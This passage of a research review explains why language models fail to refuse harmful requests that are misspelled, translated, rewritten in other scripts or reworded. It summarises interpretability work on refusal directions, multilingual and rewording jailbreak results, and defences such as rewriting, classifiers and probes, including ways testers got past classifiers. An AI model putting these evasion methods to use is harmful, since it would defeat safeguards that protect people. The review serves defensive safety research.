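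Ceccatelli and colleagues also tested the models separately on transcription and spoken comprehension, and several that did well were among the easiest to jailbreak. Adding made-up words to the mixed-language requests reduced refusals further, and refusals kept falling as more words were added. Native speakers had checked that the meaning of these requests could still be recovered. Most of the other speech and image tests lack such a check.

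## Why a model can understand a request and still fail to refuse it

Several of the speech models that transcribed best were also among the easiest to jailbreak, so understanding a request doesn't guarantee refusing it. To find out why, researchers can inspect the values that an open model computes between receiving a message and answering it. Those values suggest that recovering the words, recognizing the harm and refusing are partly separate steps.

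### From fragments to a refusal

Take the scrambled sentence *The lbirray oenps at nnie on Staudray*. The model turns each token into an *activation*, a list of numbers that is usually several thousand long, and revises it in each of its layers. In simplified form, every layer does this:

new activation = old activation + information from other tokens + further processing.

Attention supplies information from other tokens, so the fragment *ray* can draw on *l* and *bir*, and later tokens can draw on all three. These models process text from left to right, so *lbirray* can't draw on the word "opens" after it, but tokens after "opens" can combine the two. The intended meaning therefore probably builds up over several layers and is most complete near the end of the message. The last tokens belong to the chat template, and the model begins its answer from there, where it can draw on the whole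 request.

If the request were harmful, a refusal would depend on four steps.

| Step | What can go wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into tokens | A familiar word becomes unrelated fragments | Harder reading, though the model may recover |
| Recovering the words | The model arrives at the wrong words or none | A reading failure |
| Recognizing harm | The words are right, but the activation looks like that of a harmless request | A harmful answer |
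| Deciding to refuse | The activation reflects the harm, but not in a way that triggers a refusal | A harmful answer |

Real models don't keep these steps strictly apart, but the table is still useful because it distinguishes the failures in the bottom two rows. Both produce a safety gap and look identical in the model's behavior, so telling them apart requires examining its activations.

### The refusal direction

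Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activation *x* at a template token after each one. The *refusal direction* is the difference between the two averages:

*r* = (1 ÷ 128) Σ *x*(harmful) − (1 ÷ 128) Σ *x*(harmless).

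Averaging removes most of what varies from one request to the next, such as its topic, and keeps what the harmful requests have in common. Every layer and template token gives a slightly different *r*, so the researchers chose the one that controlled refusals best on other requests while changing little else. The strength of the refusal signal for a new request is then

*s* = (*x* · *r*) ÷ ‖*r*‖.

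Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then *r* = (4, 0), and *s* is the first number, which is 5 for a typical harmful request and 1 for a typical harmless one.

A difference in averages could be a side effect of refusing, so the researchers also changed the activations. When they added *r*, the models refused harmless requests. One model, asked how yoga benefits physical health, replied that yoga could be dangerous. When they erased the direction, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. The direction therefore helps cause refusals. The effect may not always be so strong. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a replication, reports that steering against the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

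An input can also weaken the signal without changing the request. In a test on a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues added a computer-generated string of characters to 128 harmful requests. The signal fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas a random string of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the computer-generated string. The test covered only one string and one model, and a misspelled request contains no such string, so distortions may well weaken the signal in some other way.

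#### How single is the direction?

Later work shows that a single direction is a useful summary of how refusals work, but not a complete account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that 11 kinds of refusal have different directions, although steering along any of them has much the same effect on refusals and over-refusals. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found that two models have backup features that stay inactive until researchers switch off others.

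The refusal direction also doesn't respond only to harm. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals that mean "I won't" with refusals that mean "I don't know". They wrote 213 sets of closely matched questions and tested six models on them. At the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike, their similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The two kinds of refusal became more distinct in later layers.

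A model that can't make sense of distorted text might produce a strong signal along much of the same direction without recognizing any harm. Son and colleagues used clear questions about things the model could not know, such as fictional people, so applying their result to unreadable text is a guess. Still, that possibility is a reason not to treat a strong refusal signal as proof that the model understood the request.

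### Evidence that recognition and refusal are separate

Arditi and colleagues warned that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their method couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because the harmful requests were mostly the same ones the models refused.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness along a different internal direction from refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make models interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's internal assessment of whether the instruction was harmful. They also found that further training to accept harmful instructions hardly changed this assessment. A model may also represent a request as harmless and still refuse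 it, which would be one cause of over-refusal.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) argued in *Knowing without Acting* that a model's signals for recognizing harm and for refusing become less related as a request passes through the layers. They found a direction for each signal by comparing harmful and harmless requests, with and without the parts of the model that matter most for refusal. The two directions were almost opposite in the early layers, with a similarity of about −0.9, but about as unrelated as two random directions in the deepest layers.

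Unrelated directions could still work together, so interventions provide more important evidence. In one test, the researchers added the harm direction while a model responded to 100 ambiguous prompts, half asking for stories and half for instructions. In another, they added the refusal direction to 100 harmless requests.

| Model | Ambiguous prompts read as harmful, with the harm direction added | Share of those refused | Harmless requests refused, with the refusal direction added |
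|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 9.5% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 93.2% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 93.8% | 18% |

Without the added harm direction, Mistral interpreted 27% of the ambiguous prompts as harmful and Qwen 8%, and neither refused any of them. But making a prompt seem harmful was nearly always enough to make these two models refuse. Only Llama often interpreted a prompt as harmful without refusing it. It usually wrote something dark and attached a warning instead.

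Even in the Llama result, the model may be behaving correctly when it recognizes a dark theme and keeps writing, because a grim story is not a forbidden request. In the examples that Wu and colleagues print, Llama did refuse when the added harm direction made a request for instructions look dangerous. For example, it refused a question about how to silence someone, which it had originally answered with advice on politely asking the person to speak more quietly.

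Wu and colleagues also switched off the parts of each model that matter most for refusal, then strengthened the harm direction up to 20-fold. The output became more toxic, but refusals stayed at 0%. This shows that recognizing harm can't produce a refusal without those parts. The experiment gives little evidence about whether recognition can fail to produce a refusal when those parts are intact, as they are when a model reads a distorted request.

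Together, the two studies provide good evidence that harm and refusal have different internal signals, but much weaker evidence that a working model often fully detects harm and still fails to refuse.

#### Do all jailbreaks fail at the same point?

*HARC* (2026) reports that successful jailbreaks suppress either the harm signal or the refusal signal before the model starts writing, and that different classes of attack affect the two differently. By contrast, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, found that a correction computed from one class of jailbreak also weakened quite different classes, which suggests a shared mechanism. The findings are compatible if attacks act at different points but all leave the refusal signal too weak. Researchers would still have to measure where the failure occurs for any particular distortion.

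### Four explanations and what they predict

Wei and colleagues' hypothesis of mismatched generalization explains why a model would fail to refuse requests written in unfamiliar forms, but not what goes wrong inside the model. Three other explanations would either fill that gap or replace the hypothesis.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Safety training included too few inputs of this kind | Refusals weaken as inputs become less like the training examples, even when the model understands them |
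| The model recovers the meaning too late | Signs of harm appear only in late layers, and plain English has no such problem |
| The model recognizes harm but doesn't act on it | The harm signal is about as strong as usual, and the refusal signal is weak |
| The model's representations are flawed more generally | The same attack works on models that represent ordinary text alike |

These can be true together. Too little training on a form could be the reason why its harm signal fails to trigger a refusal.

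Late recovery is somewhat plausible at first. Prakash and colleagues found that the activations for harmful requests grew more similar to the refusal direction with each layer, up to the layer where they had measured that direction, which was layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. If a scrambled word's meaning became clear only after that layer, the request might miss much of this increase.

### A test in 18 languages

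The most detailed test of these explanations, *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), uses foreign languages instead of misspellings. It pairs each of 385 harmful English requests with a harmless one of similar length and structure, and presents both in 18 languages. The languages fall into four groups, from those with plentiful training data, such as English and French, to those with little, such as Yoruba and Zulu. Each request appears in four forms: translated, translated back and forth, written in another script, and with only the harmful part translated. The paper tests three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

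With ordinary translation, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the languages with the most data and over 70% in the two language groups with the least. It refused none in Yoruba. Changing the script had opposite effects in different languages. Llama failed to refuse 99% of Korean requests written in Latin letters, but the other two models refused every French request written in a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters.

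These rates overstate the safety gap because the study counted every response that was not a refusal as a success. It filtered out incoherent responses only by checks such as language and length, so an irrelevant answer in good English would pass. This matters most for the changed scripts, where many of the successes may be misread requests like those Bin Safi found with Arabizi.

#### What the activations looked like

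Ifebi and colleagues next trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations. They measured its accuracy as the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the first three groups of languages, the probe scored at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, but in Yoruba and Zulu its score fell almost to 0.5 in late layers.

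In the third group, which includes Hindi, Turkish and Swahili, the models often failed to refuse even though a probe could usually detect the harm. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm signal was present but had too small a component along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

In the two-number example, suppose a harmful request in Hindi has the activation (2, 4) and its harmless twin has (2, 0). A probe can easily separate them by the second number. But the refusal signal is the first number, which is 2 for both. If the model refuses only when that number is above 3, it will answer both requests.

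The researchers also compared the direction that marked harm in English with the directions that marked it in other languages. Even for the languages with the most data, the angle between them was 40 to 65 degrees. For the languages with the least data, it was close to 90 degrees, so the two directions had almost nothing in common. If refusals depend on the English direction, a harm signal at 60 degrees to it contributes half its strength, and one at 85 degrees contributes less than a tenth.

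The refusal direction carries over between languages, as *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) had already argued, but harmful and harmless requests are closer together along it in other languages than in English. The distance between them fell from 9.7 in English to an average of 5.3 in the other languages for Qwen, from 6.1 to 3.8 for Aya, and from 2.8 to 0.75 for Llama. Llama had the largest proportional drop and also refused least reliably overall.

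#### Which explanations survive?

*Minionese* provides evidence against late recovery, at least for translation. The differences between languages were already present halfway through the models and didn't shrink in later layers. Scrambled English could behave differently, because the model can handle the word well once it has reassembled it.

The results support a weaker version of "recognized but not acted on", in which the model seems to detect the harm only faintly. Ifebi and colleagues looked for cases in which the harm signal was at full strength and something suppressed the refusal, and they found none in any model. Usually the harm and refusal signals were both too weak.

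A probe can also find differences that the model never uses. The harmless twins replaced phrases such as "inciting violence" with phrases such as "encouraging peace", so a probe might score well by detecting the topic of violence, even if the model did not represent the request as harmful. The researchers also used the same cut-off, 0.95, to judge whether a signal was strong enough in every model and layer, although the typical size of activations varies. The finding that refusal signals weaken is therefore more secure than the finding that they fall just below a threshold.

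Too little safety training could explain the overall trend, but the languages with little safety data also have little other data. Swahili is a partial exception. Its failure rates reached 95% in Aya and 96% in Qwen, far higher than those of some other languages with similar amounts of data. The researchers take this as a sign that fluency and safety can develop separately during training. But the models also separated harmful from harmless requests unusually badly in Swahili, so poor understanding could be part of the cause.

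Readable distortions of English avoid the problem of scarce training data, since English has more training data of every kind than any other language. If a model understands a harmful request in misspelled English and answers it, a general lack of English training data can't explain the failure.

### Ordinary rewording also works

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request even when the text isn't distorted. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests reworded in fluent, correctly spelled English. They had a language model reword each of 100 harmful requests about 1,000 times, without asking it to make the requests more likely to avoid a refusal.

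GPT-4o answered none of the 100 original requests when asked once, and three when asked up to 100 times. With the plain rewordings, it gave at least one unsafe answer for 67 requests. Rewordings based on a more elaborate method raised that to 89.

A single rewording worked much less often. On average, about 22 of 1,000 plain rewordings worked on GPT-4o, compared with 36 of 1,000 with the elaborate method. Automatic judging of so many attempts also leaves many chances for error, so it is safer to count only the requests for which at least ten plain rewordings worked, which were 38 of the 100.

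That count also allows a fairer comparison with repeating the request unchanged. If at least 1% of a request's rewordings work, 100 random ones will include a success at least 63% of the time. Trying 100 rewordings of each request should therefore succeed for at least 24 of the 100 requests, compared with three when each original was repeated 100 times. The two tests used slightly different settings, but rewording clearly achieved more than extra attempts alone.

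Distortion therefore can't be the whole cause of these failures. Late recovery can't explain them either, because the rewordings used ordinary words that the model would have split into familiar tokens and understood at once. Some rewordings may have made the request more innocent, which would make an answer easier to excuse. In a test on GPT-3.5, rewordings succeeded less often the closer their meaning was to the original.

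Too little training on varied requests explains the result better, provided that the variety includes wording as well as spelling. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had seen the original requests in training, which would explain why it refused them so reliably and would mean that its refusals depended partly on familiar phrasing. GPT-4o is an old model, and developers have had time to train on more varied requests. But given this result, distortion studies should test misspelled versions of a request against an equal number of fluent rewordings, as well as against the clean original.

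### Do models share a deeper flaw?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that a jailbreak is more likely to work on a second model if it works well on the first and the two models represent text similarly. From this they argue that poor generalization of safety training is not the main problem. If it were, a jailbreak's success might depend on the accidents of each model's training.

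They tested 20 open models on 313 harmful requests, each altered by 33 jailbreaks. To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt among the activations of each model. The similarity of the models is

neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either.

The similarity score would be 1 if both models grouped the prompts identically. None of the 380 model pairings had high similarity when success on one model was a poor guide to success on the other.

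Jailbreaks might transfer between similar models simply because those models had similar safety training. To test this, the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one case, this raised the similarity between the two models from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked more often on the model it imitated, even though the imitating model had not been trained on the other model's responses to harmful requests.

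This is good evidence that jailbreaks exploit something beyond the details of safety training, but it doesn't show that the shared representations are faulty. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model understands it and gives a useful answer, and imitation could also have made the two models alike in those abilities.

The argument may also apply less to distortions than to other jailbreaks. The later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), reports that prompts which give the model a persona transfer between models far more often than prompts in cipher. It attributes the difference to quirks in how each model handles ciphers, though some of the 20 models were very small and may have been unable to read them. Misspelled English lies between fluent prose and a cipher, and light misspelling is surely closer to prose. If so, light distortions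 should transfer fairly well and heavy ones poorly.

The best explanation so far for readable distortions is that safety training covers some forms and wordings better than others, and where it covers them poorly, the harm in a request produces a signal too weak to make the model refuse. Most of the direct evidence for this weak signal comes from tests of small models with translated requests, so we can only infer that the same thing happens with misspellings.

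### Does reasoning before answering help?

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If that text includes a clean version of the distorted request, the model then processes ordinary tokens that its safety training covers well. Bin Safi's results suggest that this can help the model refuse, since small models usually refused more often when they first wrote the request out normally.

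But reasoning can also lead a model away from a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues studied this in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 undistorted harmful requests that it normally refused. They used steering to weaken the refusal signal and varied what happened to the reasoning.

| Refusal signal | Reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Original | 0% |
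| Weakened | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Weakened | None | 70% |
| Weakened | Written anew with the signal weakened | 94% |
| Normal | Copied from the run with the weakened signal | 48% |

The original reasoning helped the model refuse. The model answered 39% of the requests with that reasoning and 70% without any reasoning. When the model wrote new reasoning under the weakened signal, that reasoning instead made it more likely to answer. Text from such a run was enough to get answers to 48% of the requests even after the signal had returned to normal. The written reasoning therefore partly determines whether the model refuses.

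If a distorted request produces a weak refusal signal from the start, the model might begin reasoning as if the task were harmless, and each further sentence could make a refusal less likely. Or it might first restate the request in plain words and then refuse it. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because the researchers kept the signal weak throughout the model's reasoning and answer. A distortion affects only the user's message, so a clean restatement could still produce a refusal signal of normal strength.

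The order of the reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. A model that decodes the whole request before planning an answer gets another chance to notice the harm, while one that solves the task as it decodes may be halfway to an answer before the full request is clear. The model also has to decode the request correctly, and reasoning doesn't guarantee that. On harmless problems with keyboard slips, GPT-5.4 did worse when it could reason at length. Yang and colleagues tested a single small model, so the percentages may not apply to other models, and they did not check whether the reasons it wrote determined its answers.

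## Hardening models, and whether the contest will follow the CAPTCHA pattern

If restating a distorted request in plain words helps a model refuse it, developers can require that step. They can also train the model on distorted requests, or add a second system that reads the conversation and can stop it. All of these defences also block some harmless requests, and they are likely to do so more often for people whose everyday writing looks unusual.

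### Restoring plain text

Simple software can undo some distortions before the text reaches the tokenizer, for example by deleting invisible characters or replacing a Cyrillic *а* with a Latin one. Correcting spelling is riskier because the intended word is uncertain. A program may turn a surname into an ordinary word, and it can't determine whether "form" should have been "from" without interpreting the sentence. Beyond simple cases, the cleaning program has to be a language model itself.

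Broomfield and colleagues built a defence of this kind. One model rewrites the user's message, including any words in pictures, as a plain English instruction. The protected model receives that instruction, and if it refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the system discards this trial answer and the protected model answers the original message. The researchers tested the defence on GPT-4o, using the two kinds of picture attack that had worked best against that model and harmless requests in the same formats. They also tested NeMo Guardrails, a widely used safety tool from the chip company Nvidia.

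| System | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 6% | 17% |
| The rewriting check by itself | 14% | 6% |

The last row shows why the combination works. If the check misses 14% of harmful requests, GPT-4o answers 44%, and the two fail independently, then 0.14 × 0.44 = 6.2% should get past both. The observed rate was almost exactly that, so the check seems to catch requests whether or not GPT-4o would have refused them in their original form.

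Rewriting takes more computing time, since every accepted request requires three runs of a model instead of one. The rewriter also has to read at least as well as the model it protects, as Broomfield and colleagues recommend. A weaker rewriter that can't make out a distorted request may produce an innocent guess. The protected model would then approve the guess, read the original correctly and answer it.

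### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (2023) added distortion instead of removing it. It made several copies of each message, changed random characters in each, ran the model on all of them and used the majority response. It mainly targeted computer-generated strings that jailbreak a model only if nearly every character is right. Random changes break these strings, and the method reduced their success rate to below 1% on several models of the time.

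A few more typos are less likely to disrupt a misspelled request, because they leave its meaning intact. Voting also strengthens whichever response is already more common. If the model refuses 80% of the altered copies, a vote among five of them results in refusal 94% of the time. If it refuses only 40%, the vote results in refusal just 32% of the time, so voting weakens the defence. Running several copies also takes more compute, and the added typos can lower the quality of harmless answers. Classifiers, which judge a conversation without altering it, have since taken over most of this work.

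### Training on distorted requests

A developer can train refusals directly by using a program to distort requests whose right response is already known, then training the model to respond as it would to the clean versions. The training must also include distorted harmless requests, because otherwise the model can learn to refuse anything distorted, which is easier than learning to find the harm. Broomfield and colleagues suspected that something like this had happened with ciphers, which are probably more common in safety training than in the rest of a model's training data.

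The best-known test of how far such training carries over used language games like Pig Latin, in which speakers change every word by a fixed rule. In *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*, Peng and colleagues (2024) used both existing games and ones they made up. Harmful requests in these games succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B to refuse harmful requests in one of their own games. It learned to do so, but still failed to recognize harm when they changed the rules slightly. They concluded that safety training "fails to generalize across different linguistic formats".

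The study, with Long as first author, appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, but the experiments date from 2024 and the models are old. Its result is still a clear warning about narrow training. When every training example follows the same rule, traces of that rule are a reliable cue for refusing, and training does little to make the model learn anything more general. The experiment is weaker evidence about what would happen if the model trained on 50 games.

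#### Is it better to train on many distortions?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests written in many forms probably helps it refuse them in new forms, though the evidence is indirect. When the forms vary, the harm is the main thing the refused requests have in common. Similarly, networks trained on imitation CAPTCHAs handled new styles better when the training puzzles were more varied.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) give another reason to expect it. They found that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of tricks, so an attack that looks new is often a new combination of old ones. Models trained on varied combinations of these tricks resisted unseen jailbreaks well. But the set covers jailbreaks in general, and a made-up spelling rule may not be a combination of the tricks in it.

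*AttentionSwitch* (2026) seems to contradict Peng and colleagues. Its method selects a few of the model's attention heads (the components that carry out attention) and adjusts their strength. The model rejected 96.6% of attacks after training on three families of harmful examples, and 96.4% after training only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. In both cases, it wrongly refused about 10% of harmless requests in a test of over-refusal.

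The two results may be compatible. The jailbreaks in the training families mostly add text around a request and leave its words intact, so a model that has become more sensitive to plain harmful requests can still recognize the request. Language games and readable distortions both change the words themselves, so language games are the closer comparison, though light misspelling changes the words much less.

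Nobody seems to have tested whether training a model on many readable distortions protects it against new ones better than training it on just one. An experiment could train one copy of a model on a single distortion and another on many, using the same total number of examples for each, and then test both on distortions left out of the training. It would also need to include harmless requests in every form, to catch a model that had only learned to refuse strange text.

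### Classifiers that read the answer

A model usually answers a misspelled question in ordinary spelling, so a classifier that checks the answer doesn't need to read the distortion. To get past the classifier, an attacker has to get the model to disguise its answer too, which tends to make the answer worse.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are models trained on synthetic examples to enforce written rules, work partly in this way. The tests published so far concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around it. Attackers could scatter a request through a long harmless text, or get the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question.

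Both tricks used up effort that the model needed for the task. Two disguises of this general kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Those are losses of 34% and 56% by the jailbreak-tax formula, and the lower score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But the difference between the two is a reason for caution, because attackers can look for disguises that lower the score less.

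The newer system judges each part of the answer together with the request. To save computation, a simple probe first checks the activations that the protected model computes anyway. It averages its score over a run of tokens, so that one odd token doesn't get an exchange flagged. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a separate classifier, and the final decision gives the two roughly equal weight. The whole system adds 3.5% as much computation as the older classifiers did.

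Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak, meaning a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all eight test questions. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts. If the new system were no stronger, they would be expected to find 3.7 and would find one or none about 12% of the time. So the new system is probably stronger, but the count alone doesn't prove it. Outside the bounty programme, experts with automated tools did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

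In a month of real traffic, the new system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the first version, but their rebuilt copy of that version refused only 0.073%, so the new design may account for little of the improvement. The refusal rate can also be much higher for a small group, such as people who type Arabic in Latin letters, without changing the overall average much.

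#### Reading a model's internal signals

Open models can have internal checks too. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested one on two vision-language models that send each token through a few of many specialized parts, called experts. The researchers trained a simple detector on the scores the model computes to choose experts. The detector uses the scores at the last token of the request, before the model has written anything.

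| Model | Average error rate | Harmless requests refused | Score on general exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 33.6% | 3.0% | 43.0% |
| With the detector | 4.4% | 5.5% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-VL | 67.8% | 3.0% | 43.0% |
| With the detector | 5.4% | 12.0% | 37.0% |

The error rate averages four kinds of harmful request and one kind of harmless request. No other method in the study came close to the detector's error rate. Telling Qwen to check the image for danger made it refuse 56.5% of the harmless requests. The best version of extra training lowered Kimi's error rate to 25.0%, but Kimi then refused 28.5% of the harmless requests. The last column shows that Kimi lost six points with the detector. The detector doesn't change how a model answers, so Kimi probably lost those points because the detector blocked exam questions.

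The test used harmful combinations of pictures and text, and nobody tried to fool the detector. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests often fail to generalize to new data. Probes could do especially badly on distorted text, because a probe that has learned to recognize typical wording, rather than harm, will lose its cue when the spelling changes.

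### Retraining after each new attack

*Rapid Response* (2024) assumed that some jailbreaks would always get through and tried to shorten the time they stayed useful. When a new one appeared, a language model wrote many variations on it to train an input classifier. After seeing one example of each strategy, the best version cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. The factor was smaller for attacks less like the examples, though still more than 15.

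Later work tries to harden models before a real attack happens. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* trains one model to invent jailbreaks and another to resist them. The attacking model began with ideas from research papers. In its first round, it succeeded 73% of the time against one specially hardened model and 57% against another. Training the defending model eventually reduced the attacker's success rate to 7%. That is impressive, but it measures safety against only one attacker, and a person might try something that the attacking model never generated.

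*Steering Beyond the Support* trains a defence without example attacks or knowledge of any particular jailbreak strategy. Instead, it simulates the internal activations that a jailbreak might produce and trains on those. If most distortions weaken refusals in a similar way inside the model, the defence could work against distortions that nobody has invented yet.

### How well disguises work on recent models

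The strongest published evidence on commercial models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies agreed that the answer was harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
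|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and framings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Rewording guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row covers 46,956 attempts on each model, using six techniques that included Base64, ciphers and role-play. In 2023 a Base64 attack worked on about a third of requests to the leading models. An inability to read the requests probably doesn't explain the fall in success rate since then, at least for Base64, which GPT-4 could already follow, but the test didn't measure comprehension. It also tried each technique only once per request, so an attacker who sends hundreds of randomly misspelled versions might still succeed.

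People seem to have the same difficulty jailbreaking models with disguised requests. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports on a challenge in which participants tried to jailbreak models by hand. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families of technique, at 9.4%. The highest was 17.2%.

The results for rewording are less encouraging. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst, although a stronger attacking model may explain part of this. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under guided rewording mostly because it declined to reply more often. It replied to only 56.1% of guided attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the attack succeeded at nearly equal rates, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 resisted a single persuasive rewording better than the other two models even when counting only requests that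 got a reply. That attack succeeded on 0.7% of those requests, compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. The test included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure how many ordinary users Fable 5 would also have turned away.

### The two contests compared

CAPTCHAs and refusals both depend on a difference in how people and machines handle distorted text, but the two sides have swapped several roles.

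| | CAPTCHAs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distortion | The defender | The attacker |
| Who has to read it | Nearly every visitor | Only the model |
| Who can train on it | The attacker | The defender |
| How often the trained system must succeed | About 1% of the time | Nearly always |
| What better machine reading does | Ends the defence | Opens gaps, then may help close them |

The first two rows favour the attacker on refusals. A website had to keep its distorted letters readable for its customers, but someone attacking a model has no customers to keep.

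The third row favours the developer. CAPTCHA solvers won because they could be retrained and human visitors couldn't. With refusals, the defender is a model, which can be retrained. A developer can also make labelled examples with almost no effort, because a harmful request is still harmful after a program misspells it.

A solver, however, needed far less from its training than a developer does. Salman and Bicakci retrained their detector on pictures that a website had altered to mislead it. With correct labels, about 1,800 examples raised its accuracy on altered pictures from 0% to 67%, but six times as many raised it only to 71%. Reaching 67% after roughly 200 puzzles is good enough for a solver. A model that refused 67% of harmful requests would not work as a safeguard, particularly against someone who can keep trying, so a developer also needs the later gains, which come slowly.

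People who want to break a CAPTCHA can see a new distortion as soon as a website uses it, because the website has to show its puzzle to everyone. But an AI developer may not hear of a new disguise until after it has worked, or may never hear of it.

Base64, in the last row, has already gone through both stages. Learning to read it opened a gap in GPT-4, but the Anthropic models in Franco's test almost never answered harmful requests written in it. It isn't clear from this why the gap closed. The newer models may understand Base64 so well that their ordinary refusals apply to it, or their developers may have added it to the safety training. The next code should be safer from the start if the first explanation is right, but will need its own safety training if the second is.

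### Patching or convergence?

People who expect endless patching can point to two decades of CAPTCHAs, in which every fix worked only until somebody adapted. People can invent an unlimited number of codes, and in 2025 researchers found that more capable models were more vulnerable to harmful requests in invented codes because they were better at learning them. Training a model against one language game didn't protect it from similar ones. If Fable 5.1 really is easier to persuade than its predecessor, gains don't always last either. Developers can't solve the problem by making models refuse all oddly written requests, because too many honest users write that way.

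The CAPTCHA record can also support the case for convergence. The attackers won that contest, and they were the side that could learn from examples. With refusals, that side is the developer. Readable distortions are also a much smaller target than codes in general, because they must fall in the narrow range between ordinary text and text that people can't read. A program can produce examples across most of that range. Research on the inside of models gives some support too. Ball and colleagues found that a correction for one class of jailbreak also worked on others, and that successful jailbreaks noticeably weaken a model's internal representation of a request as harmful. Repairing that representation would not require a list of every distortion.

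The main question is whether refusal uses the same understanding that lets a model answer. If it does, each improvement in reading will also improve refusal, perhaps after a delay. The evidence is mixed. Small models often refuse more once they have written a request out plainly, which suggests that they already have the knowledge they need to refuse. But in the tests with many languages, models could distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally and still produce a signal too weak to trigger refusal.

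Convergence looks more likely for readable distortions, at least in the best-protected commercial models. These models have little trouble reading mild misspellings, developers can easily generate training examples, and a check on the answer doesn't depend on how the question was spelled. Fixed disguises much stranger than misspelling already fail almost every time in Franco's test. Patching seems more likely for newly invented codes, because the attacker can choose a form that no training set contains. If distortions stop working, attackers can still reword their requests, which already works far more often.

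### What CAPTCHA designers did next

When programs learned to read the letters and recognize the photographs, CAPTCHA designers began to judge visitors by their behaviour. Companies that run AI models can do something similar by examining a user's requests together. One misspelled question is not unusual, but 200 misspelled versions of the same question from one person are suspicious, even if the model misjudges every version.

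The CAPTCHA record gives only modest support for relying on such signals. The photograph solver built by Plesner's team was blocked after 20 runs when it didn't hide its network address. Salman and Bicakci's solver passed every session from an ordinary home connection, in a private browser window with no browsing history, even though it moved the mouse in straight lines. The main difference was that it used the screen and mouse instead of browser-automation software, which leaves traces that websites look for. The checks apparently detected that software but missed a solver that didn't use it. Attackers on AI models could likewise spread their attempts over many accounts or make them look less alike.

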